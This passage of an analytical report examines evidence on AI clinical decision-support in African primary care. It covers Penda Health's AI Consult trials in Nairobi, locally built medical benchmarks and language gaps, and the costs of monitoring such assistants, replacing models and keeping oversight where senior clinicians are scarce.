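Korom and colleagues probably overstate how much clinicians learned. The share of visits in which the treatment plan started red fell by 10 to 15 points, and they conclude that clinicians avoided one important initial treatment error for every 7 to 10 patients. This assumes that every plan with a red alert contains an important error and that plans without one contain none. The physicians found errors in 68% of treatment plans left in red, but also in 54% of those left yellow and 34% of those left green. If learning moved 10% to 15% of visits from red to yellow, the error rate would fall by only about 2 points, or one error for every 50 to 70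 patients. If it moved them all to green, clinicians would avoid one error for every 20 to 30 patients. Disagreement among the physicians may make these gains look smaller than they were, but one error avoided for every 7 patients is still hard to believe.

Clinicians may have learned to give better care, or only to avoid the model's alerts. Checking a child's breathing rate because the model used to flag it is a habit that will help patients with or without the software, while typing a stock phrase only avoids a pop-up. Physicians could help tell these apart by rating the clinician's first draft at each stage, since the published ratings cover only the final notes.

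### Whether skills fade

Clinicians may instead lose skills if they come to rely on the assistant. Agweyu and colleagues raise this risk in the trial paper and cite Budzyń and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). That study found that doctors who had been using AI during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, did worse when they worked without it. Because the study was observational, it can't rule out other changes over the same period as the cause.

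The result may not carry over to Nairobi, because the tasks differ. In a colonoscopy, AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor is still searching, so the doctor may search less carefully. AI Consult responds after the clinician has entered a decision, so the clinician still practises making the decision and then gets feedback on it, which is closer to how a supervisor teaches. This is a good reason to expect more learning and less skill loss than with a tool that gives the answer first.

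A clinician who trusts the alerts to catch mistakes may start entering hasty first drafts. If that had been common at Penda, more visits would probably have started with a red alert, but fewer did. The study lasted only 11 weeks, though, and skills may take longer to fade. Clinicians also seem to prefer quick answers over teaching. Version 1's long response, which usually included a teaching point, fell from 22% of use in June 2024 to 9% in September as clinicians turned to the one-paragraph summary.

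The started-red rate can't show whether clinicians learned or lost skills, because Penda measured it while they had the tool. Researchers have to see how they work without it. The Kenyan trial may already allow this, because its comparison group probably included both clinicians who had just lost access to AI Consult and colleagues who had never had it. The expert panel has already rated the notes from about 1,000 of that group's visits. If the former users wrote better plans than their colleagues, they learned something that lasted. If their plans were worse, clinics should worry about how clinicians will work when the internet goes down.

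## Testing against local diseases, guidelines and languages

Expert raters have scored language models' answers above those of local doctors on cases written by Rwandan community health workers and Kenyan nurses. But those cases were complete and mostly in English. Small models that can run offline did much worse in Hausa. A high score has not guaranteed better care either. GPT-4o came close to the top in the Rwandan test, but AI Consult, which uses it, made no clear difference to treatment failures in Penda's trial.

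### What a US exam leaves out

Developers often test medical models on questions from the US licensing exam. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) is an African alternative, with 15,275 questions in English from 621 contributors in 16 countries. GPT-4o did best of 30 models on the expert multiple-choice questions, getting 79% right, about 9 points less than on the US questions. All 30 models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

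Some of this gap probably reflects differences in local medicine. Olatunji and colleagues point out that African cancer patients typically seek care much later, and that treatment depends on the medicines and equipment a clinic has. National rules also differ. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues note in *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) that Nigeria requires a positive test before malaria treatment and prohibits chloroquine for falciparum malaria. Local shorthand also causes errors, as when the model misread abbreviations in Penda's notes.

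But the African questions may also be harder. Models did better on questions that named an African place, apparently because trainees had written most of them and made them easier. So the 9 points can't all be attributed to missing local knowledge.

Local disease rates matter even when a model's medical knowledge is sound. Suppose a model judges from symptoms whether a patient has malaria, with 95% sensitivity (it flags 95% of patients who have the disease) and 90% specificity (it correctly clears 90% of those who don't). The table shows the expected results for 1,000 patients at each of two clinics with different malaria rates. The lower rate, 2.6%, is what researchers found in Kano outside the malaria season.

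| | Clinic where 30% have malaria | Clinic where 2.6% have malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with malaria | 300 | 26 |
| Patients correctly flagged | 285 | 25 |
| Patients wrongly flagged | 70 | 97 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 20% |
| Patients with malaria whom the model misses | 15 | 1 |

The model performs equally well in both clinics, but in the second, four out of five flagged patients don't have malaria. The same clinic can face both situations in a single year. A clinic in Kano can't use results from a test in Nairobi, let alone an exam in the United States, to judge how far to trust a flag in a given month.

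### Cases from Rwandan and Kenyan health workers

In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to describe typical patients and record a question about each. General practitioners and senior nurses answered as if running a telephone advice service, and five models answered the same questions. Six senior doctors then rated the answers to a random sample of questions on 11 measures, including accuracy, omissions and likely harm. The researchers removed questions on which the raters could not agree, leaving 506.

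Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o both averaged about 4.5 out of 5. Every model outscored the clinicians, and Gemini averaged 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. For 105 questions, the models worked entirely in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. Meditron produced nothing usable, and the other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than they did in English. The English questions were different, which may explain some of the drop.

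*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with 507 cases from nurses in three Kenyan counties. The models were GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, a small medical model from Google. Six Kenyan family physicians scored the models between 4.25 and 4.72 for following guidelines, compared with 2.86 for Kenyan doctors. For not leaving out critical information, the models scored between 4.16 and 4.68 and the doctors scored 2.58.

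The doctors probably give better care than these scores suggest. Most of them had less than a year's experience, and they wrote their answers by hand. Their typical answer was 100 words, while the models' typical answers ran from 377 to 1,015. The models were told to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, using local guidelines, while the doctors were told to advise a nurse, who would already know much of what a professor might spell out. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks were not equivalent and that raters may have guessed who wrote what.

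The raters also agreed poorly with each other, with agreement ranging from slightly worse than chance to moderate, depending on the measure. This may be partly because nearly all the models' scores were close to the maximum, which leaves few differences for raters to agree on. That would also explain why the test barely separated the five models. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*, propose building test questions from Kenya's national guidelines instead, which would let raters settle many disagreements by checking the guidelines.

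More seriously, both teams excluded difficult material. In Rwanda, nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions, some because they lacked information a clinician would need. Kenyan doctors also removed incomplete cases. A real assistant would receive such questions every day, and neither test shows whether the models would ask for the missing facts or guess.

A smaller study in Lagos tested health workers using a model, rather than the model alone. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Moosa, Malumi and colleagues (2025) had 36 doctors, nurses and community health extension workers answer 15 women's health questions with and without ChatGPT-3.5. Clinicians rated the assisted answers higher, mostly for completeness and empathy. Safety scores were already high and changed little. But extension workers were less likely than doctors or nurses to disagree with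 ChatGPT. If that holds more widely, the health workers with the least training are the most likely to pass on advice that doesn't suit Nigeria.

### When "refer today" is too late

*IyàwóBench* tests how well models judge the urgency of a fever. Its 200 invented patients were generated from statistics on 1,200 real visits to clinics in Oyo State, Nigeria. The right answer is immediate referral for 100 of them, same-day referral for 60, and treatment at the clinic for 40. The first version, from May 2026, scored each model's safety as the share of the 100 emergencies that it did not assign to treatment at the clinic. All six models scored 100%, but the scoring software could hardly ever read the answers from two of them, and it counted unreadable answers as safe.

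*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) used the same patients to show what cannot be seen from that score alone. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies not left at the clinic, of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Emergencies referred immediately, of 100 | 100 | 100 | 23 |
| Same-day cases rated correctly, of 60 | 5 | 5 | 31 |
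| Mild cases kept at the clinic, of 40 | 21 | 31 | 38 |
| Overall accuracy | 63% | 68% | 46% |

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, rated 77 of the 100 emergencies as fit for referral later that day. A delay of several hours can be fatal for a patient with meningitis. The old score counted same-day and immediate referrals as the same, so the model looked perfectly safe.

Gabriel and Olawuyi therefore propose strict sensitivity, the share of emergencies that a model refers immediately. They also propose an escalation bias index, which is the old safety score minus the share of mild cases kept at the clinic. A rule that refers everybody immediately scores 1 on this index, and a well-balanced model scores close to 0. But the index has the same flaw as the old score. Llama 3.1 8B gets 0.05, the best result of the three. If the index used strict sensitivity instead of the old score, the model would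 get −0.72, which would show that it immediately refers too few emergencies.

The paper's third measure gives penalty points for each mistake. A model gets 20 points for leaving an emergency at the clinic, 8 for rating an emergency as a same-day case, 5 for leaving a same-day case at the clinic, and 1 to 3 for referring a patient too urgently. This weighting is sensible because missing meningitis is much worse than an unnecessary journey. However, the published scores don't match the weights. The paper puts Llama 3.3 70B first at 1.86 points per patient, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1.91. Applying the weights to the paper's own counts gives between 0.9 and 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B and between 0.7 and 0.9 for Claude, which reverses the order. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 8B scores about 3.8. The paper also classes Llama 3.3 70B as a model that under-rates emergencies, although it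 referred all 100 emergencies immediately.

Excessive caution also causes harm, which is easy to underestimate from a test in which half the patients are emergencies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred 19 of the 40 mild cases. If an ordinary clinic saw 1,000 patients with fever and could safely treat 900 of them itself, the model would, at the same rate, send about 430 patients to hospital unnecessarily. Many would have to pay for the journey, and health workers might soon stop trusting the model's referrals.

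The test's labels also need checking. In the first version, one author set them without a panel of physicians. Claude and Llama 3.3 70B each disagreed with 55 of the 60 same-day labels, so the labels may be wrong as well as the models. Some of those 60 patients have sepsis, which many doctors would always treat as an emergency.

Gabriel and Olawuyi work for Iyawo Health, which runs a Claude-based triage service in Oyo's clinics. They write that the service handles 60,000 patient visits a day at 50 health centres with a perfect safety record. That would average 1,200 visits a day per centre, more than Penda's whole network sees, so the figure is hard to believe. The finding about Llama 3.1 8B doesn't depend on that figure, and anyone can repeat the test with the published cases.

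### English, Hausa and Swahili

Language matters more for community health workers and voice-based services than for AI Consult, because Penda's clinicians write their notes in English. Gabriel and colleagues wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa, and tested six models on them. One question was whether a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months may stop treatment. Stopping early can lead to drug-resistant disease. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines, from −1 for a harmful answer to 2 for a correct one.

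Five small models that can run on local hardware scored an average of 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A larger model, accessed through Google's Gemini service, fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. Some of the small models' failures would be obvious to anyone. MedGemma returned nothing for most of the Hausa questions, and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes replied in Swahili. Other answers were fluent but wrong, which is more dangerous because the errors are harder to notice.

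The study covers only 128 answers, and its team overlaps with the one behind *IyàwóBench*. The two raters also disagreed about what counted as harmful. In the original ratings, 38% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful, but this fell to 25% after the researchers settled on a definition. Still, both raters independently found the large gap between the small models and the larger one.

This gap creates a difficult choice for clinics without reliable internet, which may only be able to use a small model. Small models were weaker in English too. In *AfriMed-QA*, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) mostly scored between 40% and 60%. Specialised medical models don't solve the problem. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical test, found that the strongest commercial models stayed accurate in every language tested, while open and specialised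 medical models lost more accuracy in the lower-resource languages, especially Swahili and Zulu.

When bilingual medical experts corrected the translations in the same test, some scores rose and others fell. A machine-translated test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, so a clinic shouldn't rely on translation software alone to adapt an English exam. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) covers 56 models and languages including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. But its multiple-choice questions require only the letter of the right option, so they can't show whether a model writes usable advice in Wolof.

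Speech adds another step where errors can enter. In the Rwandan study, linguists checked every transcript and translation against the original recording. They corrected 79% of the first 2,784 English translations, which came from a local translation tool, but only about 4% after the team switched to GPT-4o. Even the models that worked in Kinyarwanda received corrected transcripts. A live telephone service has no linguist to correct errors, so the 0.15-point loss probably understates the loss its users would experience.

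### Local guidance in Penda's prompt

Penda adapted AI Consult to Kenya through its prompt, and kept adjusting the prompt as clinicians complained. Korom and colleagues describe setting the alert thresholds as mainly a matter of wording the prompt well. Penda added worked examples, for instance, so that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert.

This approach works best for problems that staff have already noticed. For a condition that the instructions don't cover, the model relies on its general training, which may reflect practice in richer countries. It can also ignore an instruction, as the model in Kano did when it kept giving priority to high blood pressure. Somebody has to update the text whenever a guideline changes or a medicine runs out. A clinic could include its recent malaria test results in the prompt to help the model account for how common the disease is locally, but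 using last season's results could be worse than including none.

Penda's prompt also suits its own clinics, which have laboratories and pharmacies on site. A rural dispensary that copied the prompt would get alerts about tests it can't do, and might get no advice on when to send a patient elsewhere for one.

### Better accuracy without better safety

One experiment gives some idea of how much written guidance can achieve. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. The "deployment conditions" were the kinds of supporting text that came with each question, not different clinics. A radiologist had marked which wrong answers could lead to serious harm or delay.

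| Text supplied with the question | Correct answers | High-risk errors | High-risk or unsafe errors made with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Short explanation by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Results of a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

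The multi-step search produced more correct answers than the single search, but also slightly more high-risk errors and more confident errors. A hospital that chose between them on accuracy alone would pick the one that looks less safe. Filling the model's input with as much retrieved text as it could hold hardly helped, and 74.0% of answers were correct.

The clinician's explanation made by far the biggest difference, but the clinician knew the right answer when writing it. Penda's staff can't write guidance that way for a patient who hasn't arrived yet. Their guidance comes closest to such an explanation for common, predictable mistakes, such as giving antibiotics for simple diarrhoea. For an unusual patient, the model's performance may be closer to that in the first row of the table.

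Dangerous errors were also concentrated in a few questions. When the models answered without supporting text, more than half chose a high-risk answer on each of the worst 15 questions, and 33 of the 34 did so on one of them. If clinical cases follow the same pattern, switching models won't remove the worst errors. But multiple-choice radiology is very different from primary care, so this needs testing on local cases.

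No written test includes everything that happens in a visit. The clinician has to find and record the important facts, read the advice, accept it and persuade the patient to follow it. Health workers in Kano followed only about a third of the model's recommendations. Sivanathan and colleagues conclude that only trials under real conditions, not good test results, can provide evidence that a tool is ready.

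Local tests are still worth running first because they can rule out a model cheaply. Mwaniki and colleagues spent $3.86 to get GPT-4.1's answers to all 507 Kenyan cases and $8.68 to get o3's, although paying doctors to rate the answers costs far more. A model that can't answer a tuberculosis question in Hausa shouldn't be used with patients in Kano, but a correct answer is only enough to justify a trial.

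### Where nobody has tested

Most of Penda's clinics serve low- and middle-income neighbourhoods of Nairobi, and the Nigerian trial also took place in a city. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published comparable results from a rural clinic or an ordinary government health centre, where a health worker may lack a laboratory or the recommended medicine. The Kenyan test cases come from a wider area, including Kakamega and Uasin Gishu counties in the west. Iyawo's service runs in Nigerian government clinics, but its published tests use invented patients.

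Two of the four Horizon1000 countries, Rwanda and South Africa, also seem to lack published results from real visits. The evidence described above includes a test using health workers' questions for Rwanda, but only medical exam questions in Zulu for South Africa. *AfriMed-QA* is entirely in English, so it offers little guidance to clinics that work in French or Portuguese.

There is even less evidence on most African languages. Doctors have rated models' clinical advice on 105 questions in Kinyarwanda, and Hausa speakers have scored answers to 12 questions. Iyawo Health says its service also works in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, but the patient cases in *IyàwóBench* are in English. Some models may be unable to handle other languages. In a non-medical test, the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that a model answered reliably in Swahili but often failed or switched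 to English in Fon, Sotho, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara.

A model that does well in each language separately may still struggle when people mix them. Mwaniki and colleagues note that Kenyan patients and health workers often mix languages and dialects in the same conversation, but their study did not test this.

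## What it takes to monitor an assistant in daily use

Penda stores every check AI Consult makes and has staff who study the results, which is more than most clinics could do. But its monitoring is much better at showing whether clinicians respond to alerts than at finding patients who came to harm. Staff safety reports recorded two deaths in about 40,000 visits during the 2025 study. In the later trial, researchers telephoned patients and learned of six among fewer than 10,000.

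### The log and the hidden alerts

Penda's electronic record runs in the cloud, so data from every clinic is stored in one place. Korom and colleagues report that clinical leaders could look up what the model received, what it returned and the clinician's final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day, or about eight per visit. That was far too many to read, so managers relied mainly on the left-in-red rate, from which they had learned early on that clinicians were ignoring warnings.

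The left-in-red rate doesn't measure whether the alerts are right, and it can improve when the model gets worse. Suppose 350 of every 1,000 visits start red and clinicians clear 150 of them, leaving 200 in red. These numbers are close to Penda's at the end of the study. If an update then makes the model miss half of the problems it used to flag, and clinicians clear the same share of red visits as before, 175 visits start red, 75 are cleared and 100 stay red. The left-in-red rate falls from 20% to 10%, but clinicians are correcting half as many visits.

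A manager who also tracked the share of visits that started red would see it halve, but that share would also fall if clinicians had learned to avoid mistakes. Penda could tell these two causes apart because it also ran the model in shadow mode for clinicians without the tool, and their share stayed level.

This comparison group disappears once every clinician has the tool, and keeping it would be hard to defend. The young adult with chest pain who died was in the shadow group. If managers believe the alerts are sound, they have little reason to keep hiding them from half of the staff.

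A cheap substitute is to run the same old visits through the assistant every week. At 4 cents each, 200 visits would cost $8 a week. Since the records never change, a lasting shift in the colours it assigns must come from the model, the instructions or the software. Some answers will vary by chance, so staff would first have to learn how much variation is normal. The test wouldn't reveal a problem that is new to the clinic, such as an outbreak or a drug shortage, because the old records don't contain it.

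### Twelve safety reports

Since 2020, any Penda employee has been able to file a patient safety report, and the customer service team often files one when a patient may have been harmed. The reports also cover unavoidable harm, such as a new drug allergy, and serious errors that caused no harm. Penda's quality team reviews every report. For the 2025 study, reviewers also checked what AI Consult had returned during each visit.

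| What the review found | Clinicians with AI Consult | Clinicians without it (alerts hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them | 3, including an infant's death | 3, including a young adult's death |
| AI Consult failed to suggest a safer alternative | 3 | 0 |
| The record held too little information, or the patient left early | 1 | 2 |
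| Total | 7 | 5 |

Besides the chest pain, the hidden alerts were about a missed investigation for anaemia and an unsafe prescription for a newborn. Korom and colleagues conclude that following the alerts might have prevented harm in half of the 12 cases. That estimate may be too high, because the reviewers knew how each case had ended, and a warning looks more decisive in hindsight than in a busy clinic.

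The infant's case also showed that Penda's log did not yet record whether clinicians acknowledged alerts. A clinic needs to record what the model returned, what appeared on the screen, and when the clinician dismissed the alert.

The totals of seven and five are too small to show which group was safer. The low number of reports is more worrying. In the trial, Agweyu and colleagues recorded 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths among 9,691 patients. At that rate, the roughly 40,000 visits in the earlier study would have been followed by about 135 serious events, including 25 deaths. Six deaths is a small number to extrapolate from, but even the low end of the range is about nine deaths.

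Most of these events would have had nothing to do with poor care, and staff are only meant to report those that might be related to it. But Penda can't judge whether a death was related to a visit unless it hears about it.

Penda also phones patients eight days after a visit, though about 60% have no recorded answer. Its call centre phones some sicker patients after one day, and about 500 of them responded during the study. In the eight-day call, Penda asks whether the patient has since gone to another clinic or a pharmacy. The answers are a poor warning sign of unsuitable prescribing, since 7.9% of patients who had received an unsuitable medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only suitable ones. Patients who want an antibiotic may be satisfied when they get one, so a clinic could reduce the share who go elsewhere by prescribing more unnecessary drugs.

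Patients can't report a bad alert either, because they never see the assistant's screen. This problem also exists outside Kenya. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026), a white paper from Duke University's Duke-Margolis health policy institute, notes that patients and families are often the first to notice safety problems, but many don't know when AI is involved in their care. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2025) searched a limited sample from its statewide reporting system for events involving AI. One of the main uses it found was monitoring whether patients were getting out of bed, which is very different from giving treatment advice.

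As of early December 2026, no other clinic network in a low- or middle-income country appears to have published monitoring results as detailed as Penda's.

### Faults in the software around the model

Penda caught some faults before launch. In one, acknowledging a red alert set off another check, even if the clinician was still typing the next section. The unfinished section could then trigger another red alert and leave the clinician stuck in a cycle of pop-ups, so engineers changed what triggered a check. Penda also learned that clinicians needed the green tick, because without it they waited in case an alert was coming.

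Other faults appeared only in live use. The last column of the table suggests a routine check that could catch each one.

| Fault | What happened | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answers | Response times rose sharply when many clinicians used the tool at once | Log the time each answer takes and warn staff when it passes a limit |
| Late notes | Some patients had gone to collect medicines before the clinician typed the prescription | Compare the time of the alert with the time the pharmacy dispensed the medicine |
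| Irrelevant alerts | The tool asked for history, tests or readings that Penda doesn't routinely collect | Count the most frequent alerts each week and read a few of each |
| Missing data | The field for the patient's main complaint was missing from the study data from 10 April 2025 | Count how often each field reaches the model empty |
| Wrong access | In the later trial, a setting error turned the tool on for some clinicians in the comparison group | Compare the list of clinicians receiving alerts with the list who should |

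Penda sat with clinicians in every clinic and discovered that the system was slow to answer. Earlier tests had missed this, probably because too few people were using the system at once. Clinicians also wrote their notes late out of habit, which no software test could have revealed.

Korom and colleagues don't explain why the complaint field went missing, or whether the model also stopped receiving it. If it did, the assistant would have kept returning colours and advice based on less information than its designers intended, and clinicians might not have noticed.

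The researchers corrected the access error quickly. The opposite error would be more dangerous, because if an update turned the assistant off for clinicians who had come to rely on it, they might take the absence of alerts to mean there were no problems.

Monitoring also has to cover patient privacy. Penda trains clinicians to leave names and other identifiers out of their free-text notes, but its data team still found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000 notes when it checked them for the study. At 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 200 notes.

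### What the trial added

The trial's most important addition was having research assistants from outside Penda check every patient for harm. They telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and the researchers checked clinical records where necessary. The researchers had to report any serious event to PATH, the ethics committees and an independent safety board within 48 hours of learning about it, with a detailed report to follow within five working days. The board could recommend changing, suspending or stopping the trial.

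The 48-hour limit for reporting an event to the board began when the researchers heard of the event, not when it happened. If a patient was admitted to hospital on day 4, the researchers might not find out until the day 14 call, so the board could receive the report 12 days after the admission.

The board also held an early review after the first 1,000 patients, about half of whom would have seen a clinician who had the tool. By the rule of three, finding no harm from the tool in 500 patients would rule out only harm rates above about 1 in 170, so an early review can stop a disaster but can't rule out rarer harm.

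Calling every Penda patient twice would take about 800,000 calls a year. Calling one patient in 20 would take 40,000, or about 110 a day, and would find nearly 70 serious events a year at the trial's rate. That would still be expensive for Penda, but the callers wouldn't need medical training to ask whether a patient had been in hospital.

Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so when the trial ended, there was no obvious outside body to take over the safety board's role. Okumu, the Nairobi surgeon who urged caution about the early results, told NPR that even approved AI can cause harm, "so oversight has to stay active."

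### The price of finding rare harm

If an assistant seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a physician would need to read about 3,000 randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, by the rule of three. At five minutes a record, that takes 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. The model's fees for the same 3,000 visits would be about $120.

The five-minute figure is an assumption, and the calculation also assumes that the physician always recognises the harm. The table shows how the work grows under less favourable assumptions. The rows on doubling use the standard sample-size formula, set to give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

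| Aim | Records to read | Physician hours |
|---|---|---|
| See one case of a 1-in-1,000 harm | 3,000 | 250 |
| The same, if physicians recognise only 75% of cases | 4,000 | 333 |
| Detect a doubling of that harm, from 1 to 2 per 1,000 | 23,500 before and 23,500 after | About 2,000 for each period |
| Detect a doubling of unsafe or inappropriate red alerts, from 4.2% to 8.4% | 520 before and 520 after | 43 for each period |

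No primary care clinic could carry out the monitoring in the third row, but a network of Penda's size could manage the fourth. It therefore makes more sense to track common mistakes than to wait for rare injuries. However, this tracking could miss a model becoming worse at recognising a few dangerous conditions if its average alert stayed just as good.

A clinic can reduce the reading time by choosing records carefully. About 6% of visits in Penda's 2025 study led to an unplanned return. If half of all serious harms occurred in this group, the rate among these patients would be about 1 in 120, and a physician could expect to find a case after reading about 360 records, which would take 30 hours. However, reading only these records would miss patients who die at home or go to another clinic, so the clinic would still need to read some records chosen at random and ask local hospitals about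 admissions and deaths.

Language models could also read the records first. Korom and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and o3 agreed with physicians on history errors slightly better than physicians agreed with each other (kappa 0.28 and 0.31, against 0.26), but agreement was still poor. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting models screen outputs frequently and having people review the cases the models flag.

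Having physicians read only the cases that a screening model flags would save a lot of time, but they would never see the harmful cases the model missed. They should therefore also read a random sample of the cases it passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of research on models as graders, recommends rechecking the graders regularly and notes that most of the evidence for them comes from archived cases and benchmarks.

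### What a public clinic could keep

A clinic with paper records can't run an assistant like AI Consult at all. A public clinic that has just acquired an electronic record could run one, but would probably have no data team, call centre or quality department. Even in the United States, according to Duke-Margolis, many health systems lack the expertise and infrastructure to monitor AI tools. Some of Penda's system costs very little, though, and a clinic could reasonably insist on it before turning an assistant on:

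- The supplier stores every input and answer, with the time, the exact version of the model and instructions, and whether the clinician opened the alert.
- The supplier sends a fixed set of old visits through the assistant every week and reports any change.
- Staff keep a list of patients who died, entered hospital or came back unexpectedly, and someone reads those records every month.
- A named person can turn the assistant off without asking the supplier.

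The last item is useful only if clinicians can still work without the tool. Kellogg and colleagues warn that loss of skill could make it difficult to take a failing model offline, and suggest that staff regularly practise important tasks without AI. A clinic could combine this practice with its monitoring by turning the assistant off for one morning a month, though patients seen that morning would lose any protection it gives.

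A small clinic can't review enough random records on its own. If 30 clinics used the same assistant and shared the work, each would need to review only 100 records to reach a total of 3,000, which would take a physician a little over eight hours. In a programme as large as Horizon1000, each clinic could review even fewer. Kellogg and colleagues propose similar sharing between institutions, and point out that it requires every institution to log the same things in the same way.

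Pooling data across clinics also makes weak signals easier to see. A clinic that finds a single wrong dose in a month may reasonably attribute it to chance, but if ten clinics each find one and the drug is always the same, the model or its instructions probably need fixing. But pooled figures can hide a problem at a single clinic, such as an assistant that keeps recommending a medicine that has run out there.

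Clinics would also need somewhere to send reports of serious problems. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, has run a confidential channel for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972 and now takes reports about AI, according to HIT Consultant. Its engineers and clinical specialists investigate each report with the organisation that sent it, and warn others if the fault could affect them. A health ministry or a group of African universities could run a similar channel but, like Penda's safety reports, it would miss problems that nobody noticed.

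### When the model is replaced

Most of the Kenyan evidence is based on GPT-4o, which OpenAI is retiring. OpenAI (2026) removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available to software developers. On 14 October, the company announced that the August and November 2024 versions would stop working for developers on 14 January 2027. It recommends the newer GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Customers got three months' notice, although OpenAI's general policy is to give at least six for widely available models unless safety or legal compliance requires less.

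Any clinic still using the version from Penda's first 2025 study therefore has to switch models, whether or not it has the staff to test the new one. Studies of patients take too long to keep up with this schedule. The trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026, and GPT-4o shuts down seven months after that. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and describe their results as a benchmark for one moment in time.

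Switching to a better model can make the assistant worse if the clinic keeps the old instructions. Penda spent weeks adjusting the wording of its instructions until GPT-4o produced a tolerable number of red alerts. Another model may apply the same definition of "red" more strictly and interrupt clinicians so often that they stop reading, or apply it more loosely and let dangerous plans through. It may also give excellent advice too slowly to be useful.

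OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on both models and compare the answers, speed and cost. For a clinic, a careful change could take four steps:

1. Run both models on the same stored visits. Physicians then read the visits in which the colours differ, along with a sample of those in which they match.
2. Run the new model in shadow mode while clinicians continue to see alerts from the old one. This tests its speed under a real workload without leaving any patient unprotected.
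3. Turn the new model on in a few clinics, and watch the number of alerts, the response times and how often clinicians refuse the advice.
4. Keep the old model ready in case the new one has to be withdrawn.

The first step saves physicians a lot of reading. Suppose the two models give different treatment colours in 15% of 2,000 visits. Physicians would read those 300 and a sample of perhaps 200 visits where the models agreed. At five minutes each, this takes about 42 hours, instead of 167 for all 2,000. The sample is important because both models can make the same mistake.

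The clinic also has to decide beforehand which mistakes matter most. Gabriel and Olawuyi ranked models for Nigerian clinics in three scenarios, which prioritized catching emergencies, avoiding unnecessary referrals, or a balance of the two. A different model ranked first in each scenario. Their published scores contain errors, so these rankings may be wrong, but a clinic two hours from a hospital still has good reason to choose differently from one next door to a hospital.

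Kellogg and colleagues note that customers may not know when a supplier has altered a model. Using a dated version helps, and the Kano trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists a single one for the whole study. The Kenyan trial's paper is less clear. It gives the version as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but neither of the two versions on OpenAI's shutdown list has that date. Even researchers with a large budget can leave doubt about which model they tested, so an ordinary clinic will need software that records the version automatically.

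The models that grade the records change as well. OpenAI is shutting down o3 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 on the same day as GPT-4o. A clinic that replaced its assistant and its grader together couldn't tell whether a change in the error rate came from the care or from the grading. It should have the old and new graders score the same set of past records while both graders are still available.

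The fourth step, keeping the old model ready, is possible only until the shutdown date, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer. A clinic that changes models on 13 January will have one day to change back.

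## Oversight where senior clinicians are scarce

The clinics that could gain most from an assistant have the fewest people who can tell when it is wrong. More doctors would help. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial by Okeke (2023), in which posting one extra doctor to a public clinic in Nigeria improved the quality of care and patients' outcomes. But most clinics won't get an extra doctor soon. Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026), in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, cite a projected global shortage of about 10 million health workers by 2030. They also warn that models can be least safe where need is greatest, because developers have little good data on the patients, languages and clinics there.

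A senior colleague can examine the patient, usually knows more than the health worker, and can step in before the patient leaves. None of the substitutes below offers all three. The most promising combination is probably fixed rules to catch dangerous mistakes that are easy to define, plus a remote doctor for a small share of patients. The evidence for this combination is indirect, because none of the main studies tested it.

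| Substitute | What it adds | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health worker writes a plan before seeing the advice | A record of independent judgement | Time with every patient | Doesn't supply missing knowledge |
| Doctor by telephone or video | More knowledge while the patient is still there | Doctors' time | Someone must recognise which patients need a call |
| Doctor reads a sample of records later | Finds mistakes that keep happening | Doctors' time | Often too late for the patient concerned |
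| Second language model | A cheap check of every visit | False alarms | May make the same mistakes as the first |
| Fixed rules | The same answer every time | Upkeep and unnecessary referrals | Cover only mistakes that somebody foresaw |
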